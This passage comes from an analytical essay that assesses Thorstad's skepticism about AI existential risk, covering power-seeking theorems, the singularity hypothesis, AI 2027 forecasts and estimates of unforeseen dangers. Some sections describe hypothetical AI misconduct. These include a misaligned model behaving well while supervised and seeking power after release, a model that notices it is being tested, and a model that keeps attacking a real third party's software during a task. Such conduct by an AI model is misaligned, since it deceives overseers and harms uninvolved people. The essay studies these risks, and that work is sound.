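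With more options or a series of decisions, Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward choices that lead to more choices later. To illustrate the second bias, suppose Sia can pick whichever of two outcomes she likes better if she keeps her desires, but will end up with a third outcome if she changes them. If all three are equally likely to be her favorite, keeping her desires gets her the favorite two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler go further than Gallow and deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

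The third bias resembles the result about shutdown, but Gallow shows that it can favor recklessness. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Pulling the trigger can lead to more future choices than the safe option, so a randomly chosen Sia will probably pull it. A preference for more choices is therefore not the same as a preference for survival, and still less a preference for power over people.

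Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth in it but is mostly false. "Mostly false" is somewhat too strong. He shows that for most of the supposed convergent means, there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue them, but he acknowledges that he cannot say how often a real AI would face such decisions. He ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems will want, if they want anything.

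*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends more of the thesis. In its framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one path lets an agent do everything another path does and more, a random agent is more likely to take the first path, because it can't do worse there and might do better. If the first path extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and may accept some risk to get there. Survival is an example, because a dead agent can't affect anything, and a living agent could get nearly the same result by doing nothing.

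In real choices, however, the options often offer different kinds of power that nobody can rank without knowing the agent's goals. Tarsney proves this with a case, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers the first path, because it can rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Neither path gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice of an agent whose goals we don't know.

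The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could serve an agent's goals better, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power would be almost as attractive. So if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power, instrumental convergence helps predict their behavior, unless they are already content or trying would sacrifice much of what they value. It is much less useful for predicting their behavior if they have many rivals, as even the most powerful people do now. In 2024, Carlsmith reached a similar position through different reasoning, conceding that the classic argument works best for systems that could take over very easily.

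Tarsney's argument is the closest anyone has come to a sound one, but it is heavily qualified. He doesn't claim that AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he notes that an agent might dislike seeking power for its own sake. He also says that precise probabilities may not matter much for policy, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is "more than enough to worry about".

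### Would people have to lose what the machines gained?

An AI could gain a great deal of power without humanity losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over others, the ability to make them do things, from power to do things oneself. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and the cured patients can do more too. The theorems and the instrumental convergence thesis are about the second kind of power, so anyone who infers directly from an AI's power that humans would be powerless confuses the two.

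Bales then separates three things that people might lose:

- In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Not all power over others is illegitimate. A basketball coach controls much of what the players do, but with their consent and for their benefit.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form meaningful relationships.
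- Humanity suffers disenfranchisement if it loses its influence over the course of civilization, even if daily life remains pleasant.

An AI might want power over people in order to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires a middling level of ability. A weak system couldn't control humanity, and a vastly superior one would gain little from human labor and have little reason to fear resistance. Even a system in between might do better by trading with people than by fighting them, since force invites retaliation and humans would have other AI systems on their side.

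Whether an AI would try to disempower humanity also depends on its goals. A system that has to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for control over all of civilization, but one that has to make as much money as possible, forever, might object to even minor human interference. Bales thinks which kind developers will end up with is an open empirical question. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will take steps to prevent it.

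These distinctions weaken the argument that advanced AI would try to disempower humanity, but they don't refute it. A system far beyond human ability might take the land and energy people need even if it had no interest in controlling them. But the outcomes that would clearly count as existential catastrophes, such as permanent disenfranchisement under systems with no concern for human welfare, require AI to gain extreme power. As Bales says, the case for expecting that is speculative.

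### Does a model that knows better also act better?

Thorstad's objections so far show only that arguments for catastrophe are incomplete. To show that catastrophe is unlikely, he needs evidence about how AI systems will behave. His main evidence is that language models already understand morality. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal because they can understand what people mean by it.

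Thorstad tried this on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it suggested sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give all living humans tumors to speed up the research, as in Russell's story, and it refused because that would cause unnecessary harm. It also rejected collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

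The chats with language models are good evidence against an old picture of AI as a machine that takes instructions literally because it has no idea what people care about. In the 2024 version of his paper, Thorstad complained that many arguments rely on such an agent, a "wise fool" clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't.

But a system can understand a reason without acting on it. Thorstad himself treated moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions in 2024, and he cited evidence only for understanding. He said that anyone who expects AI systems to ignore moral reasons has to argue for it. That is fair, but the expectation that they will follow moral reasons also needs an argument.

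A chat is a poor test of motivation because well-motivated and badly motivated systems would probably give the same answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* describes how a misaligned system might behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, then seek power more openly after its release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-motivated model asked to give everyone tumors would refuse 99% of the time, and a badly motivated one 95% of the time. Someone who began with a 10% credence that the model was badly motivated should lower it only to about 9.6% after hearing the refusal.

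Watching what models do when they can act would be more informative. In a hypothetical case, testers give a model a hacking task and it attacks a real software project. It continues after they tell it that the project belongs to people uninvolved in the test. Yet when they ask it in a separate chat, it says such attacks would be harmful.

A single case like that would show that a model can give the right moral answer when asked and still do the wrong thing while working on a task. It would undermine any argument that goes directly from good answers to good behavior, including Thorstad's argument from his chats. It would also count against the idea that only very simple systems pursue a goal by means their designers would reject.

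But it couldn't show how often models would behave like this in ordinary use, because a different setting might produce different behavior. It also wouldn't show that the model had a goal of gaining power for itself, let alone permanent control over humanity. Attacking one software project is closer to the bank robbery in Thorstad's comparison than to world domination, so he could fairly say that there was still no example of catastrophic goal pursuit.

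Better results in a later test would also be hard to interpret. The developers might have corrected the problem, or the newer model might have detected that it was being tested, in which case it might behave no better outside tests.

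## Will AI improve itself as fast as the high estimates assume?

Nobody has shown that AI will improve itself as fast as the classic arguments for AI risk assume, though in 2026 it improved faster than Thorstad's objections to those arguments would suggest. The dispute is about the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual skill, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual skill could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

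Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, says the hypothesis requires AI systems to improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until human history changes fundamentally. Some advocates envision machines a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful quantity and that AI may come close to the human level, but he objects mainly to the claim about growth.

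### Why the speed matters

In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument for existential risk, one system could come to rule the world because it would improve so quickly. Bostrom thought superintelligence would most likely emerge within a few years of human-level AI, and perhaps within hours. Rivals would have little time to catch up, so a single project could gain abilities that nobody could resist. Humanity's fate would then depend on the system's goals.

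If progress is slower, it is harder to explain how a catastrophe would happen. Competitors and governments would have time to react, and a less powerful system would have to rely on ordinary means such as hacking, money and influence. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith says too little about how these could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He points out that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. If the danger is decades away, safety methods designed for today's systems may also be useless for later ones.

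Carlsmith built his 5% estimate without the singularity hypothesis, so refuting that hypothesis would damage his report much less than Bostrom's book. In an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, recorded in October 2025, Thorstad said he chose the hypothesis because two excellent philosophers, Chalmers and Bostrom, had defended it, though he thought it was already losing popularity. Some people responded to his paper that they only expected AI to reach the human level and had never claimed that its growth would accelerate. He replied that this is an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. That's fair, but the weaker claim could still be alarming, because a million AI systems, each slightly better than the best human scientists, might be dangerous without being a thousand times more intelligent than anyone.

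### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Bostrom's model is simple enough to show what the two sides disagree about. If I is the intelligence of the best AI system, then

dI/dt = E / D

where dI/dt is how fast I grows, E is the research effort, and D is the difficulty, meaning the effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Bostrom calls these "optimization power" and "recalcitrance". Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that effort doubles whenever intelligence does, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. What happens next depends on the difficulty:

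| Each time intelligence doubles, difficulty | Time for each doubling, in months | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| halves | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … | just under 2 years |
| stays the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 10 years |
| doubles | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | about 1,000 years |

If difficulty halves each time intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, this hyperbolic growth would make intelligence infinite after exactly two years. In Bostrom's own example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. This can't literally happen, so something would have to stop the growth, but it might stop far above the human level. If difficulty instead doubles each time, the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

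In the table, doubling intelligence only doubles the research effort. But a company might also learn to run twice as many systems on the same computers, in which case effort would quadruple. Even if difficulty doubled each time, intelligence would then keep doubling every year. So a skeptic has to show that research gets harder fast enough to cancel out the extra effort.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

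Research usually gets harder over time. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the capacity of computer chips rose 18-fold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

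This is persuasive as a general rule, but he concedes that several defenders of explosive growth already include it in their models. Chip capacity also kept doubling about every two years throughout that period because companies kept increasing their effort, and self-improving AI is supposed to provide the same kind of increase.

His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for thinking and writing code and 10 for waiting while an experiment runs. Even an infinitely fast AI programmer could only cut the project to 10 days, making research ten times faster. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can suddenly build thousands of times faster.

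Physical limits will eventually stop any growth. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad cited OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that even human-level AI would require a revolution in energy. But these limits are reassuring only if they stop growth before AI becomes dangerous, and Thorstad doesn't show that they would.

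He also doubts that more computing power makes AI proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he thinks few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements.

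Whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale. Researchers measured progress in chess and Go with Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. One candidate is now the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In 2026 that length was doubling every few months.

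Finally, Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is about eight billion. We can therefore conclude little from a period of accelerating growth unless there is a reason to think it will last through many more doublings. On the forum, he added that a few sudden leaps could take AI to superintelligence without sustained growth, but that this claim is harder to defend and gives up the original argument from repeated self-improvement.

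In the abstract of the 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible". In the journal version he calls them "undersupported", but still says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His arguments give better support for calling it unproven than false. They are good reasons to think a thousandfold increase within months is unlikely, but they have little bearing on a tenfold increase over several years.

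### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent systems. If a system that is 10% more intelligent can design a successor that is another 10% better, the gains compound. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed by a fairly small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

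Thorstad answers that one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful, can't show that the pattern will hold through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that intelligence isn't the same as the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have done what he did. These objections are decisive against the argument from Turing, but they don't show that the proportional relationship will fail.

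Bostrom suggested that AI might stay easy to improve because researchers could quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain, train systems on much larger libraries, or run them on better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but says none of it implies that the improvements would be large enough and last long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be enough, or that AI might reach a level of general reasoning where it could suddenly improve itself. Thorstad objects, with some justice, that these suggestions restate the hypothesis without adding evidence for it.

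Bostrom's most important argument is that difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles, as in the top row of the table. He supposes that people put a constant amount of effort into AI and that its capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with the history of chips and software. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 then takes no more effort than going from 1 to 2, so each additional unit takes less effort. Once AI does the research itself, growth becomes explosive.

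Thorstad says this misreads history, because the effort rose 18-fold and because chip capacity isn't intelligence. The point about effort is weaker than it looks, because doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. Even if the last doubling took 18 times as much effort as the first, adding a unit of capacity took roughly 100,000 times less effort by the end. Bostrom defines difficulty as the effort per unit, so the difficulty of improving chips fell almost as fast as he supposed.

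Thorstad's case therefore depends on how intelligence grows with chip capacity. If every doubling of capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence went up 18-fold, and self-improvement would eventually fade. But if intelligence grows in proportion to capacity, Bostrom's model still leads to an intelligence explosion. Neither philosopher has a measure of intelligence that could show which assumption is right.

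### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

The later parts of Thorstad's series turn from the general theory to predictions with dates. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* tried to predict when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It predicted that this system would speed up AI research substantially.

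They used two methods. One extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", forecasts when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and an engineer's real work. For example, an AI might do well on short tasks with automatic scoring but struggle with a huge codebase. To illustrate with invented numbers, if AI reached top scores in January 2027 and then needed five months to close each of three gaps, the forecast for the superhuman coder would be April 2028.

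Part 20 of "Exaggerating the risks", which also appeared on the EA Forum, is about this method. Thorstad had already criticized *AI 2027* in his podcast interview, where he called the people behind it serious but said they could have done better. He said they had brought in a blogger to write a story that spread quickly online, but the research behind it was below the standard needed to establish their views, and some of it had never been done. Only the complaint about the research bears on whether the dates are right, because a reader can't judge a forecast by how vivid the scenario is.

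The "benchmarks and gaps" method is weak because, according to *Comments on AI 2027*, people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the original ones. In the example above, two forgotten gaps of five months each would move the date to February 2029. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously unlike real work, but granted that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. *Comments on AI 2027* also calls it implausible that computing power and algorithms would both keep improving exponentially after 2028, even at half the earlier rate. Thorstad has a similar doubt about sustained growth.

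The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times. An early update of the two models gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a chance of roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. The project then replaced the models and began to forecast a similar milestone, when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

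Kokotajlo (2026) explained that AI had improved at coding faster than expected. He now thought the length of tasks it could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he lowered the task length he thought the milestone required from three years to one. If the doubling time stays at four months, that reduction alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

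Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and estimated that progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. It also added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that the milestone required a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed of working without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

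The result depends much less on the starting point than on the assumption that the doublings will continue at this rate. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. If the true figure were 1.2, the same calculation would give 33 months, only a year longer. Part of the evidence that the doublings will continue at this rate comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026), reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, found that such a survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

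Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods, based on task length, programming speed and company revenue, gave similar dates. But all three extrapolate from the same few years of rapid growth, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that growth will continue. The forecasters' model now includes the time it takes to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better software. This makes a very fast explosion less likely and brings them closer to Thorstad on this point.

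### What the evidence of late 2026 changes

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

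METR also analyzed OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. Loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In his paper, Thorstad had cited scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, as a reason to expect progress to slow. Those formulas did suggest a slowdown, but loss fell faster instead. The claim that progress will accelerate is therefore less extraordinary than it was, and Thorstad's argument that exponential inputs bring only linear gains looks weaker. However, a faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence is growing faster.

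The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is mixed. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted by djbinder on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Thorstad is right that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, but a much better researcher can solve a backlog of hard problems that had defeated everyone else. However, AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, whereas mathematicians can check a proof with a computer.

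Epoch AI tested something closer to self-improvement in October. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%. Two newer models did better, but those models already knew about the method. This is only one task, but it shows that AI can speed up research a great deal without yet being good at finding the new ideas that repeated self-improvement would need.

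OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, supports Thorstad's doubt about bottlenecks. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If agents did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. However, the share is rising quickly, and METR had criticized Anthropic's report in May for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

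None of this affects Thorstad's argument from physical limits, or his point that growth has to last. If the pace of improvement has doubled once, that could be the start of the hyperbolic curve in the table or the steep part of a curve that soon flattens, as population growth did. To tell which, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work, and to know how much of the rise came from extra spending.

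### Why fast progress isn't a probability of catastrophe

Even certainty about powerful AI would raise some risk estimates by only a few percentage points. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people could build the systems he feared by 2070. Raising this to 100% and keeping his other probabilities the same increases his original risk estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. The estimate would still depend on whether such systems would seek power, whether they could get enough of it, and whether people could stop them.

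Speed could also change those other credences, because developers would have less time to notice and correct a dangerous system. How much it changes them is a separate judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if AI improves explosively and 1% if it doesn't. Raising the chance of explosive improvement from 10% to 40% takes their total risk from about 6% to about 21%. For a second person, who puts the risk at 2% with explosive improvement and 1% without it, the same change takes the total from 1.1% to 1.4%. Both could conclude from METR's measurements that explosive improvement is more likely, but the measurements can't show whether the risk in that case is 50% or 2%.

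## Can a risk estimate rest on dangers nobody can describe?

An estimate can reasonably include something for dangers nobody can describe, but there is very little basis for deciding how much. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-caused dangers at 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics.

Some people say they know the danger from engineered pandemics but won't describe it. When Thorstad asked effective altruists about the biological threat, including some who worked in biosecurity, they answered that the details were an information hazard, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. Thorstad said in an interview that he had asked one very senior effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. One of the people he approached conceded that Thorstad couldn't be expected to believe a claim they wouldn't defend in detail.

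### The regression to the inscrutable

Thorstad thinks these cases are part of a wider pattern he calls the regression to the inscrutable. When researchers examine a feared cause of extinction and find that it probably wouldn't kill everyone, people start to worry about causes that are harder to examine. He gives asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war as examples, and credits effective altruists with showing that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. That leaves future biotechnology and future AI, where he sees hardly any evidence.

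About 98% of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from four entries with little direct evidence: AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and "other" human-caused dangers. These add up to 18.7 percentage points. The rest of his list, which covers climate change, nuclear war, other environmental damage and natural hazards, adds about 0.3. (All the entries together come to slightly more than his overall 1 in 6 because the figures are rough and two disasters could occur in the same century.) Without the four entries, the total would be about 1 in 310. Removing only the unforeseen dangers would lower it much less, to about 1 in 7.

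Pierson and Gibert (2025), who interviewed Thorstad for the podcast Bio(un)ethical, suggested that a sensible list would look just like this, because if scientists can show that asteroids and climate change are unlikely to end humanity, most of the remaining concern should be about things they can't rule out. Thorstad agreed that any substantial risk this century has to come from an exotic source, but he denied that this is a reason to think such a risk exists.

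Gibert compared the problem to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book but also believes that the book must contain a mistake somewhere. Suppose the book has 50 sentences, and she rechecks 49 and finds them all true. If she knows from some other source that one of the 50 is false, it must be the last. But if she suspected a mistake only because any sentence might contain one, finding 49 true sentences should make her more confident in the book and gives her no reason to distrust the last. Thorstad thinks existential risk is like the second case, because nobody has independent evidence that the total risk is high.

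Suppose someone gives ten dangers a probability of 1% each, for a total of about 10%, and research then rules out six of them. The total should fall to about 4%. To keep it at 10%, the person would have to raise the other four to about 2.5% each without learning anything new about them. That would be a mistake, but Thorstad hasn't shown that Ord made it, since Ord may have put AI at 1 in 10 for reasons unrelated to asteroids.

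Pierson offered surveys as possible independent evidence. She said that ordinary Americans and Chinese people put the risk between 1 in 20 and 1 in 7, and that specialists put it at about 1 in 20. Thorstad answered that individual responses vary widely, as one would expect if hardly anybody knows. The respondents have also heard many of the same stories about AI and pandemics, so their answers aren't independent of the list.

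Thorstad also makes the stronger claim that when the more plausible stories failed, the less plausible ones should have become less likely too. In the example, the four remaining dangers would drop below 1% each. He compares the situation to the boy who cried wolf. This would be a good argument if one group had confidently predicted all ten disasters by the same method. But several of the dangers on his list are natural, and our species has survived natural hazards for about 300,000 years, so we could have known without detailed study that their risk per century was small. Learning that supervolcanoes are unlikely to kill everyone should therefore barely change our estimate of the risk from a technology not yet invented. The same problem affects his point that most species last for millions of years.

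A danger may lack a public description because nobody knows of a mechanism, because the people who know of one keep it private, or because something smarter than us would invent the mechanism. These cases roughly match Ord's entries for unforeseen dangers, engineered pandemics and AI, and Thorstad's objection isn't equally strong against each.

### When nobody knows of a mechanism

The lack of a known mechanism is good evidence of safety only if people would probably have found one by now. Nobody has had a chance to look for the dangers of a technology that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes's point that the biology of 2085 can't have left any evidence yet applies even more strongly to fields that don't have a name. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, attributes the novel threats to human activity, the part of the world that changes fastest.

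There are historical grounds for including unforeseen dangers in a risk estimate. In 1930, eight years before the discovery of nuclear fission, few people would have listed nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. Anyone who had left room for an unknown invention would have been right. But Ord now puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, about 33 times lower than his figure of 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers. That figure is much too high if the typical surprise is like nuclear weapons, but it could be too low if the typical surprise is more like AI and Ord is right about AI. The estimate for unforeseen dangers therefore depends heavily on what someone already thinks of the foreseen ones, and can't give a skeptic any additional reason to worry.

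Pierson and Gibert raised the example of 1930 themselves, asking whether it would have been reasonable then to look for dangers in new technology. Thorstad replied that a foundation that refused to feed people in the Great Depression in order to help future generations wouldn't have known what to do with the money. It might well have funded eugenics, which many rich Americans of the time favored. This is a good objection to spending money on unknown dangers instead of known needs, but not to the probability, because a danger can be real even if nobody has any idea how to prevent it.

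He gave a similar answer when Pierson compared the search for true but surprising predictions to looking for needles in a haystack. He said that success depends on how often the searchers recognize a needle and how often they mistake hay for one. Suppose that one in a thousand imagined dangers is real, and that the searchers always recognize it but wrongly pick out 5% of the others. They will then pick out about 50 false dangers for every real one. Nobody knows the true error rates, but people who study unprecedented disasters rarely get feedback that would help them improve.

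### When the mechanism is a secret

There is a serious case for secrecy about biological threats. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian 2024) cites a 1999 email in which al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A software company can usually fix a flaw once somebody reports it, but a flaw in the human immune system is much harder to fix. The best defenses, such as cleaner indoor air and protective equipment, may also be the same whatever the threat, so there is less to gain from publishing details.

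Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the harm of disclosure with an invented case. A new weapon design accounts for 5% of the catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and will become widely known in ten years anyway. If someone reveals it today, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20, so the risk from that design rises by half. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, but by their own assumptions it should add 2.5% *of* the total. If the total were 1%, it would rise to 1.025%, not to 3.5%. That increase is a hundred times smaller than they suggest, though it still means a lot of expected deaths from one careless disclosure.

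Secrecy weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. When people fail to produce an argument after repeated requests, that normally suggests they don't have one. But people who follow a policy of silence will stay silent whether their argument is good or bad, so outsiders can't treat the silence as evidence of a high risk either. People in biosecurity might refuse to discuss a weapon whether its chance of ending humanity was 1 in 30 or 1 in 30,000.

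Ord's estimate also requires more than a secret mechanism, and people can discuss much of the rest without the biology. Bakerlee and Alexanian think it is fairly safe to talk about an imaginary respiratory virus that kills 99% of the people it infects and spreads as easily as measles, as long as nobody speculates about how it works. If that virus infected all eight billion people, about 80 million would survive. Historians, farmers and engineers could study whether 80 million scattered survivors would be able to rebuild, and the answer would be useful to a reader of Ord's list.

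*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* is more pessimistic about public discussion. It treats even thinking about how likely a disease is to cause extinction as hazardous, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to decide how to divide spending between biology and AI. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish likewise consider the harms of secrecy as well as those of sharing.

Thorstad's suggestion of a government agency seems a sensible compromise. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that it can be right to disclose a threat very carefully to a few people who could develop countermeasures. Similarly, reviewers with security clearances could examine the evidence and publish only their estimate of the probability. Until someone does this, outsiders can give private knowledge some weight as testimony, but they can't tell whether it supports 1 in 30 or a much smaller number.

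### When the mechanism would come from something cleverer

Thorstad complained that Carlsmith says too little about how AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. The standard reply to this kind of complaint, from Yudkowsky and others, is that a beginner who plays chess against a world champion can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict a single move. A beginner who could predict all the champion's moves would be about as good as the champion.

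This reply is good but limited. In chess, a gap of 1,800 Elo points, roughly that between a novice and a world champion, implies odds of about 30,000 to 1 in the champion's favor. Anyone who demanded to know the winning moves in advance would misunderstand why the champion is the favorite.

But the beginner's confidence depends on a lot of other knowledge. Both players know the rules, the champion has a record of thousands of games, and everyone agrees that the champion is trying to win. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a contest between humanity and a future AI. The starting position also matters, since a champion with only a king and pawns would lose to a competent club player with a full set of pieces. People would start a contest with an AI in control of the power plants, factories and armies, unless they had already handed them over.

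The chess comparison is therefore an answer to "how would it win?" only for someone who already accepts that the AI would be far more capable than people in the ways that matter and would be working against them. Thorstad disputes both, so he could accept the comparison and keep his low estimate. It is also reasonable to ask for at least a rough plan of how an AI only slightly better than human experts would win, just as a chess player can usually explain roughly how a slightly stronger opponent tends to win.

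### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

A low estimate depends on an argument too, and the argument might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this idea twelve years before Ord published his list. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

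The probability of catastrophe is the risk if a scientific report's argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. The report can give only the first of these risks.

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. In Ord and colleagues' example, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula is then 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The table adds three other sets of assumptions.

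| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is flawed | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 | about 1 in 30 |

The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is, if anything, higher than 1 in 1,000. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even careful experts with a lot at stake make such mistakes. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7.

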